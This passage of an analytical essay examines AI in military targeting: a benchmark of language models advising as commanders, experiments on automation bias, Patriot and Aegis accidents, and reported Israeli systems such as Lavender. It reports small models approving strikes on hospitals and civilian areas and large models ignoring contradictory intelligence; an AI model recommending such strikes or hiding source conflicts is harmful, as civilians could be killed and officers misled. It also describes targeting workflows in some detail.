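*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model took the role of commander and recommended a course of action. Three AI judges then used checklists written by military lawyers to decide whether the recommendation was legal. The table gives the share of legal constraints that the recommendations complied with.

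| Type of model | Models tested | Legal constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85–92% |
| Large open models | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick | 76–82% |
| Small models that can run on a laptop | Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B | 31–39% |

The most common violations were disproportionate force (38 per cent of the total) and attacks on protected sites (27 per cent). Small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. They did even worse after Li and colleagues compressed them to make them faster, and the score of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A large model in a data centre may therefore give better legal advice than a small one on a drone, which is an argument for cloud deployment unrelated to autonomous weapons.

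The large models had trouble with conflicting intelligence. Li and colleagues scored the military quality of each decision from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84. Its score fell to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of the information with contradictory reports, but only to 0.74 when they removed the same share. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. If one source said the warehouse held missiles and another said fertiliser, an officer who read only the model's recommendation might not learn that the sources disagreed.

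All three AI judges were also among the models tested, which could have biased the scores. Companies have released stronger models since the tests in early 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. Even a compliance rate of 92 per cent would mean 80 violations in 1,000 decisions that each involved one legal constraint. However, the scenarios were chosen to be legally difficult, so violations should be less frequent with ordinary targets.

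### Using software to look for mistakes

Supporters of military AI argue that it can make targeting more accurate by finding errors, protected sites and signs of civilians that busy people miss. The same experiments offer some support for this. The people in the Air Force trial forgot parts of their briefing, and a tool with access to all of it could have warned them. Li and colleagues found that asking models to reason explicitly raised their legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. In a separate check on 27 scenarios, models' judgments of whether a decision was legal matched those of human experts in 89 per cent of cases with the lawyers' checklists, and 71 per cent without them. Singh and Pawar found that the best model they tested caught 87 per cent of the planted errors at the first stage, without seeing the original documents.

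Error rates that would be alarming in software that nominates targets can be acceptable in software that checks them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominated buildings are clinics or schools missing from the no-strike list. A checking program finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, raising 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings are wrong, but staff only have to re-examine 67 buildings to find 18 of the 20 clinics and schools. A false warning takes time to review and may lead to a missed opportunity, while a false nomination can kill people. The program still needs recent information, and staff must not treat the lack of a warning about the other 933 buildings as proof that they are safe to strike.

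None of these experiments measured whether software reduces civilian deaths in real operations. That would depend partly on how many more targets the staff approve. Suppose a team handles ten targets a day and gets two of them wrong. New software halves the error rate and, as in the Air Force's trial in May 2026, lets the team do five times as much work. The team now handles 50 targets a day and gets five wrong, so it makes more mistakes even though each decision is more likely to be right. If it instead kept to ten targets a day and spent the time it saved on checking them, it would make one mistake or fewer.

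## How far people defer to a machine's recommendation

Nominating targets faster leads to more wrong strikes only if people approve the bad nominations. In the earlier search of 100,000 objects, the software nominated 900 real targets and 990 harmless places. Suppose officers review every file and reject 5 per cent of the real targets and 80 per cent of the harmless places. They then approve 855 real targets and 198 harmless places, so about 81 per cent of the approved targets are correct. If they reject only 30 per cent of the harmless places, they approve 693 of them, and the correct share falls to about 55 per cent.

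| Reviewers | Real targets rejected | Harmless places rejected | Targets approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,890 | 48% |
| One careful reviewer | 5% | 80% | 1,053 | 81% |
| One deferential reviewer | 5% | 30% | 1,548 | 55% |
| Two deferential reviewers in turn | 10% | 51% | 1,297 | 63% |
| One distrustful reviewer | 45% | 90% | 594 | 83% |

Adding a second deferential reviewer helps much less than replacing the first with a careful one. Even that small gain depends on the second reviewer not being swayed by the first one's approval. The distrustful reviewer produces a slightly more accurate list than the careful one does, but rejects 405 real targets in the process.

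The result of this calculation depends most on how often people reject a wrong nomination. Moving the model from a data centre to a truck would change the result only if it also changed the model's errors, or the time and evidence that the reviewers had.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation. An officer might approve a recommended strike on a warehouse although a photograph in the file shows sacks of fertiliser. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The same officer might overlook a clinic next door because the software that checks for protected sites raised no warning.

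Relying on a machine is not a bias in itself. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and an officer has no other evidence, accepting its output is sensible. An approval rate of 95 per cent therefore doesn't prove that officers are rubber-stamping, since the software may be right that often. Finding out requires identifying the wrong recommendations and counting how many of them the officers approved.

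The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. An officer can commit both faults in one shift by approving a false target nomination and then dismissing a correct warning about a school.

### Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets

In the largest military experiment so far, Israeli military personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information closed the gap. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a real targeting system for the study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In a separate essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*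 (2026), Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also warns against reading too much into a single study.

His complaint is fair, but the result is only about how much people trust software relative to other people. Soldiers can trust software less than they trust a human officer and still trust it too much. If they approved 80 per cent of the wrong targets that officers proposed and 70 per cent of those that software proposed, they would show algorithm aversion and still let most of the software's mistakes through.

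Another experiment, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), measured mistakes directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

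In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. But the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and the adjustment may not fully account for this difference in skill.

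Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it may include cases in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have stuck to their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of AI.

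In an Australian experiment, labels like those of image-recognition software did not significantly change how often trainee officers made the right decision, whether the labels were correct or incorrect. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainees in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 film clips in which a stranger carrying either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera, appeared near friendly soldiers. Only some clips had labels, and some of the labels were wrong.

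A study of this size could miss a modest effect. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves, and Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels might be wrong. An officer reviewing the warehouse has no comparable view of what is inside.

Advice had more influence on a question without an agreed answer. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answers. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their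 answers again.

The study had no control group of cadets who answered the question again without advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. The result is still relevant to proportionality judgments, because commanders, like the cadets, can't look up the answer. It also suggests that some deference to machines is the same deference people ordinarily show colleagues.

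### Random advice about whom to kill

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave participants a simulated flying task, with or without a reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments. People with the computer missed events that it failed to report (omission errors) and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it (commission errors). On the monitoring task, they did worse than people without the computer. This is one of the few experiments to test both kinds of error. The West Point experiment and most of the newer ones tested only commission.

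Horowitz and Kahn (2024) first ran the aircraft test on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, and the West Point study drew its civilians from that survey. Reliance on AI rose with people's knowledge and experience of it, then fell among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff trust AI more.

The most alarming results come from a drone simulation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures of places, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

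When the robot disagreed, 135 participants in a university laboratory reversed 58 per cent of their identifications, and 423 people online reversed 67 per cent. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The robot had told all participants that it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues had also reminded them that errors could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously. But they never learned whether an answer had been right, so they had no easy way to discover that the advice was worthless. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less confident at first, averaging about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not.

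The robot's manner made little difference. Online participants reversed 68 per cent of their answers for a talking humanoid and 65 per cent for a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Probasco and colleagues worry that a chatbot that seems like a "battle buddy" will tempt operators to use it for untested tasks. That may well happen, but participants reversed most of their answers even when the machine only displayed text.

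### Whether volunteers resemble targeting staff

Holbrook's participants were ordinary people with no training in the task, which didn't resemble real target identification. Officers who have spent years reading satellite images should do better. Radiologists are a useful comparison because they also specialize in interpreting ambiguous images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

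When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did much better, but their share still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

These numbers can replace the invented ones in the table, as a rough guide. If officers wrongly rejected 5 per cent of real targets and caught false nominations as often as the very experienced radiologists rated those mammograms correctly, about 61 per cent of approved targets would be correct. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, 52 per cent would be correct. If officers approved only 8 per cent of false nominations, the rate at which the West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer, 91 per cent would be correct. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a printed guide to its wings and tail, but an officer who has to infer a building's contents from trucks and fences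 is closer to the radiologists' position.

Real targeting also differs from all these tests in ways that could increase deference. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it didn't test how people review files late in a long night shift, with a superior waiting for targets. The machines in the experiments made frequent mistakes, and earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Better models could therefore produce fewer false nominations while reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

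On the other hand, unlike the volunteers in these experiments, targeting staff work in teams, answer to a lawyer and a commander, and may face an investigation if they kill civilians. The experiments are good evidence that people can defer heavily to bad advice, and that how much they defer varies enormously with the task. But we can't use them to estimate how often staff at a particular headquarters would catch a bad recommendation.

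### Patriot and Aegis

The US military has decades of experience with people supervising automated weapons. Patriot, the Army's ground-based air defence system, tracks missiles and aircraft and can shoot them down. In its semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and a soldier decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the errors partly to how the Army organised the work. Army guidance made automatic mode the default because crews had so little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training consisted of "rote drills" and neglected judgment. Patriot's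 reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target.

Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If Patriot had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The harmless buildings in the 100,000-object search cause the same problem, but Patriot crews had only seconds to tell aircraft from missiles.

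Breaking Defense reports that after the Tornado was shot down, the Army introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot battery still shot down the F-18. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The officer in system C, who has four seconds to approve a strike on the warehouse, is in much the same position.

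The Navy runs a similar system, Aegis. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy favours decisions by people, whereas the Army favoured decisions by the machine. Several sailors help identify each radar contact and can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction.

But this didn't prevent a worse accident in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft that was descending. More scepticism about the computer would not have saved the airliner, because the crew needed to believe the information on the screen.

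Two systems and a handful of accidents can't show which service's approach is safer, especially as the circumstances were so different. Ding (2024) offers a rival explanation in *Machine Failing*, arguing that accidents like these often originate in the way militaries buy and develop software. In another Patriot failure, the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they had not prioritised it because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Scepticism in the crew would not have repaired the software, but closer contact between crews and programmers might have.

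### Training, warnings and stated confidence

Training is the remedy governments mention most. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for it, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, the civilians took the test three years earlier, and no cadets took it before they were trained. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but that knowledge didn't predict who would resist wrong advice.

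Training also cannot help much if the organisation's rules require staff to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers rather than a biased operator. A commander who demands 100 approved targets a day has a similar effect, even without mentioning the software.

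Warnings have had mixed results. The Australian trainees had heard that the labels could be wrong, and they ignored even the correct ones. Holbrook's participants heard a similar warning and deferred anyway. The most likely reason is that the trainees could see a gun or a phone, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. If so, a notice on the officer's screen that "AI can make mistakes" will do little to reduce deference unless the file contains other evidence to rely on.

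People defer more to advice when they are told it is reliable. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested, though the description was no guide to whether the advice was right. A confidence score of 90 per cent on the warehouse file helps only if about nine in ten files with that score turn out to be correct. If the software gives the same score to real missile stores and to fertiliser stores it has mistaken for them, the score makes the mistakes more convincing.

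Explanations carry the same risk. In *Black Box Warfare*, they reduced aversion to the machine's recommendations and, according to the abstract, made people evaluate them more thoughtfully. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical research, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also found that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, which is another reason to give targeting officers dated images they can open in a few seconds, and not just a fluent summary.

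### Judging before seeing the advice

Another idea is to make people commit to an answer before the machine gives its own. Both the aircraft test and Holbrook's drone simulation did this, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more if the robot had answered first, but nobody tested that. Even if a first answer doesn't reduce deference, it leaves a record, so a superior can ask what changed if an officer wrote "probably a farm store" and approved a strike a minute later.

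Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring a period of deliberation or showing advice only on request. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found that they reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from targeting. These measures also take time. Reviewing the 1,890 nominations for ten minutes each would take 315 hours, compared with 10.5 hours at 20 seconds each, the shortest review time that some reports have given for Gaza.

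A further difficulty with nomination software is that the officer is looking at the warehouse only because the software proposed it, and so receives its advice before being able to form an independent view. Hiding the score and the summary would help a little, but the officer would still know that everything in the queue was a suspected target.

Staff could address this by mixing in files on buildings they already know to be harmless. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The officer would then have a reason to doubt every file, and the headquarters would learn how many false nominations its reviewers catch. If reviewers rejected only 30 of every 100 planted files, the commander would know not to trust the approved list, and could cut the number of targets or allow more time for each one.

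## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers say that in October 2023, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, their army measured how often its targeting software was wrong and accepted the errors. Staff checked several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as suspected militants, and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the program's list without examining the evidence behind it.

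The officers spoke anonymously to Abraham (2024) for *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the left-leaning Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. The Israeli military denies much of their account. If the officers are right, Gaza is the clearest reported case of software contributing to large-scale killing without an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024) campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, yet it classifies the Israeli tools as data processing, because a person separately decides on each attack. The tools belong with system C from the earlier example, in which an officer has four seconds to approve a strike.

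### Buildings, people and phones

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The military has confirmed that it uses the program, and said in November 2023 that the Gospel produces targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI-based targeting division generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas staff had sometimes produced 50 in a year. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which draws on seven current and former intelligence personnel, reports that the Gospel also recommends attacking the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

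According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned which characteristics known militants shared and looked for the same ones in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such characteristics for a similar "target machine": belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

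Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers train such a program on data about some known militants and a large population that nobody has classified. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, engineers can't use them to count how many civilians the program flags. To estimate that number, someone has to investigate a sample of the people on the program's list, as the officers say the army did.

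Where's Daddy tracks the phones of listed people and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have arrived home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The organization warns that phone data can't reliably show that a particular person is in a particular building, especially in a war, when people often change phones and numbers.

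### From a score to an air strike

The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a copy of Abraham's article, contains the officers' more detailed testimony. They described roughly this procedure for a suspected junior militant:

1. Lavender gave the man a score above the threshold. At its peak, the list contained 37,000 people.
2. An officer checked that the target was male, sometimes by listening to a recorded voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day.
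3. Officers entered the name into Where's Daddy or a similar program and waited for an alert.
4. Staff compared the number of civilians likely to die with a limit set in advance. One source gave the limit as 20 for each junior militant, and another as 15.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually at night. Three sources said it used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive precise ones.

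The figure of 37,000 is the largest number of people Lavender marked at any one time, and the officers didn't say how many of them the army attacked. B. recalled that the civilian limit was 15 in the first week, though staff hardly counted the people in each house then. The limit then fell to five, which ruled out many strikes on men whose families were at home, and later rose again.

The officers said the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander. One source put the number at about 300 for the 17 October strike on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. By comparison, US General Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State, the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

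The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer, E., said it stopped after the first week or two. Others said the army approved the list only about two weeks into the war, and that everyone on it went into the tracking programs some weeks after that. This makes it hard to estimate how many strikes depended on Lavender, even if every witness was honest.

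### What "90 per cent" measured

If 10 per cent of a list of 37,000 were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who were not militants. There are several reasons to think the real number was higher.

The sample was used to test whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and the army sometimes defined affiliation loosely. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it partly on data about employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained this way will tend to flag other people whose calls and contacts resemble those of a civil servant.

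The threshold also changed. "In a day without targets," B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold," and the list then filled with police officers and civil defence workers. A 90 per cent result at one threshold is weak evidence about the names added at a lower one.

A rough comparison suggests the same thing. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated in 2023 that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if a list of 37,000 people had included all of them, they would have made up only 81 per cent of it. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also looked for, could account for some of the difference, and Israel's estimate may have been too low.

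Officers could follow the wrong person even when they had the right name. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Checking that the target was male would have caught none of these errors, though it would have caught a phone passed to a wife.

### The military's account

In a written reply to the Guardian, which also reported the testimony, the Israeli military (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. It also said commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually and do not weigh it by category. The IDF denied having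 a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of the military's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the military was describing what its directives require and the officers what they did. If a superior accepts a 20-second check as an independent examination, staff can formally comply with the directive.

But the two accounts conflict on whether the army used software to predict who was a militant, and the public evidence supports the officers' account. In a lecture in February 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The denial could still be accurate if the army had since stopped using that program, or if the army counts only an analyst's conclusion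 as identifying someone. The IDF gave neither explanation in its reply.

They also conflict on whether limits on civilian deaths applied to whole categories of target. Several months before the Lavender article, a source described the same kind of rule to +972 Magazine, a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" under which staff could strike any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. This is additional testimony, but it comes from the same publication as the Lavender article.

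The Israeli military says the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Even if that is true of individual strikes, the total number of civilian casualties also depends on how many additional strikes the software made possible. Israel had hit more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023.

### What has come out since

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and seemed to come from systems for tracking the population and predicting civilian harm. Its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm how the military used the data, but an estimate of civilian harm based on those figures could be badly wrong for a house full of displaced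 relatives.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that researchers can't test the main claims without access to the software. It concludes from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

The largest addition to the testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One said he had known of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives at home, and had then cleared the strikes that killed them. The film adds witnesses but does not independently confirm the 2024 article, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the interviews.

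Abraham and Szor conclude that the army killed civilians deliberately and that in many cases the supposed target was not in the house. They point out that a UN commission has called the campaign a genocide, which Israel denies. The commission's judgement is about the campaign as a whole and doesn't establish how Lavender worked or how often officers relied on it.

Defenders of the army object that the witnesses saw only part of the process. Grobman (2026) argues in *NAZA’s allegation of a system* that intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to decisions made by others. Zlochin (2026) doubts in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This objection is reasonable when applied to the testimony of an analyst who handed over a file and never learned what happened next. It is weaker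 against the witness in the film who says he cleared strikes himself, or the source in the 2024 article who says he personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes.

Lawyers have also examined Lavender. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found it violates the law of war. Human Rights Watch said in 2024 that Israel would be breaking the law if it acted on the software's output without enough scrutiny, which the officers allege it did.

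Israeli and Gazan officials now disagree less about the death toll. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000, according to *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). Neither figure measures how many people died because of a name on Lavender's list.

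### Separating the causes

The testimony describes four factors that could each have led to civilian deaths: software that marked the wrong people, a threshold that admitted more doubtful names, hurried reviews, and orders that permitted many deaths per target. A simple calculation can show how much each might matter.

One officer, A., gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Imagine 1,000 strikes on such houses, with the wrong man marked in 10 per cent of them. The strikes would kill 100 wrongly marked men and 10,000 other people. In the table, the careful reviewers reject 80 per cent of the wrong names and 5 per cent of the right ones, like the careful reviewer in the earlier search of 100,000 objects. The lower threshold yields 1,500 names, a quarter of them wrong. With a limit of five civilian deaths, half the houses qualify, and they contain three other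 people on average. (These assumptions are invented.)

| What changes | Strikes | Wrongly marked men killed | Other people killed in the houses | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| The software never marks the wrong man | 900 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Careful reviewers check every name | 875 | 20 | 8,750 | 8,770 |
| Officers lower the threshold | 1,500 | 375 | 15,000 | 15,375 |
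| Orders allow no more than five civilian deaths | 500 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,550 |
| The software runs in a different place | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

Perfect software would have prevented only about 11 per cent of these deaths, because most of the dead are relatives and neighbours of men whom the actual software marked correctly. The stricter limit would have prevented about 85 per cent. The exact shares depend on the assumptions, but better identification can't prevent most of the deaths as long as the army bombs militants at home with many other people inside.

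The threshold is partly a technical setting and partly an order. Lavender could produce a longer list, and according to B., superiors wanted one: "They really shouted at us."

Time pressure is harder to assess. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 50 names would finish in less than 17 minutes, which suggests that B. could have spent longer on each name unless other work filled the day. Kochavi said that the targeting division had hundreds of staff. If 200 people divided all 37,000 names and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, or 31 hours per person. Ten minutes might still be too short to discover that a phone had changed hands. Another source in the AI Incident Database copy defended the short reviews on different grounds, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time.

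Automation bias, the subject of the experiments on deference, may explain less of the officers' behaviour than it seems to. The officers said their superiors expected them to treat Lavender's output like an order, so even a sceptical officer had little authority to investigate a name.

### Whether AI made the bombing possible

Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets.

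Based on the army's figures, software seems to have done more to sustain the bombing than to start it. The air force hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day, before the army had approved Lavender's list. About half were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which sources say the army attacks to pressure Hamas through civilians. Over the next 30 days, the military attacked roughly 12,300 more targets, or about 410 a day, so the bombing did not speed up after the army adopted Lavender.

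Without the software, the bombing might have slowed down sharply. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets with military value after ten days to three weeks, even though it was carrying out only 100 to 200 strikes a day. The Gospel and Lavender could keep adding targets, and C., one of Abraham's sources, said that if staff called off one strike there were "another 36,000 waiting". But a government determined to continue could have bombed with less intelligence, as Netanyahu reportedly demanded, so it is uncertain how many deaths can be attributed to the software.

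### Running the software somewhere else

The testimony does not describe any of the three programs running on a weapon. Lavender used surveillance records for most of Gaza's population, so a central computer was the obvious place to run it, though the list it produced would have fitted on a phone. A rule keeping the software in a data centre would not have prevented any step of the reported procedure.

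Moving it would also not have corrected the training data, raised the threshold or lengthened the reviews. A poor connection could have delayed the alerts from Where's Daddy, which needed current phone data. The delay might have prevented some strikes, or led officers to bomb a house after the targeted man had left.

Where the software ran could have mattered if an outside company had been running it and was willing to cut it off. Microsoft did supply cloud services to an Israeli intelligence unit. But the company would have needed to know what the software was for, and the army could have kept using a target list it had already copied.

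### Who decided

The officers trace the demand for Lavender to a policy change after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Until then, they said, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff investigated each commander at length, and several people discussed the case before a legal adviser approved it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the attack, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, too many for staff to investigate individually.

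The decision to adopt Lavender's list followed from that one, but the army could have used the scores to choose whom to investigate first, which is close to how it says analysts use its tools. Instead, it relied on a finding about a sample to let officers attack people on the list whom nobody had examined.

The limits on civilian deaths were a separate choice, and the calculation suggests that they mattered more than the software's error rate. A limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant settles most of the judgment about proportionality before anyone knows who the man is or who lives with him. A. said that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval". If so, the lawyers used their judgment mainly when they approved the limit, and an officer reviewing a strike only had to check that the expected number of civilian deaths was within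 it.

The third premise, that a person who receives advice still decides, therefore holds only in a narrow sense. An officer approved each strike, but senior commanders had already decided whom to treat as a target, how much evidence was enough and how many civilians could die. People lower down also made some consequential choices. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told Abraham.

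## The Pentagon's Maven system, from Somalia to the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the closest US equivalent to the Israeli programs. It shows staff possible targets that software has found in images, combines them with other intelligence, ranks them and helps plan the attacks. Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. By then, US forces had used earlier Maven software for about eight years in Somalia, Iraq and Syria.

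### From drone video to one screen

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to build military computer vision, which is software that recognises objects in pictures. Maven's models search satellite images, video and radar data for possible targets and track the ones that move, according to The Independent's *We want to use it for everything*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, later adopted the project.

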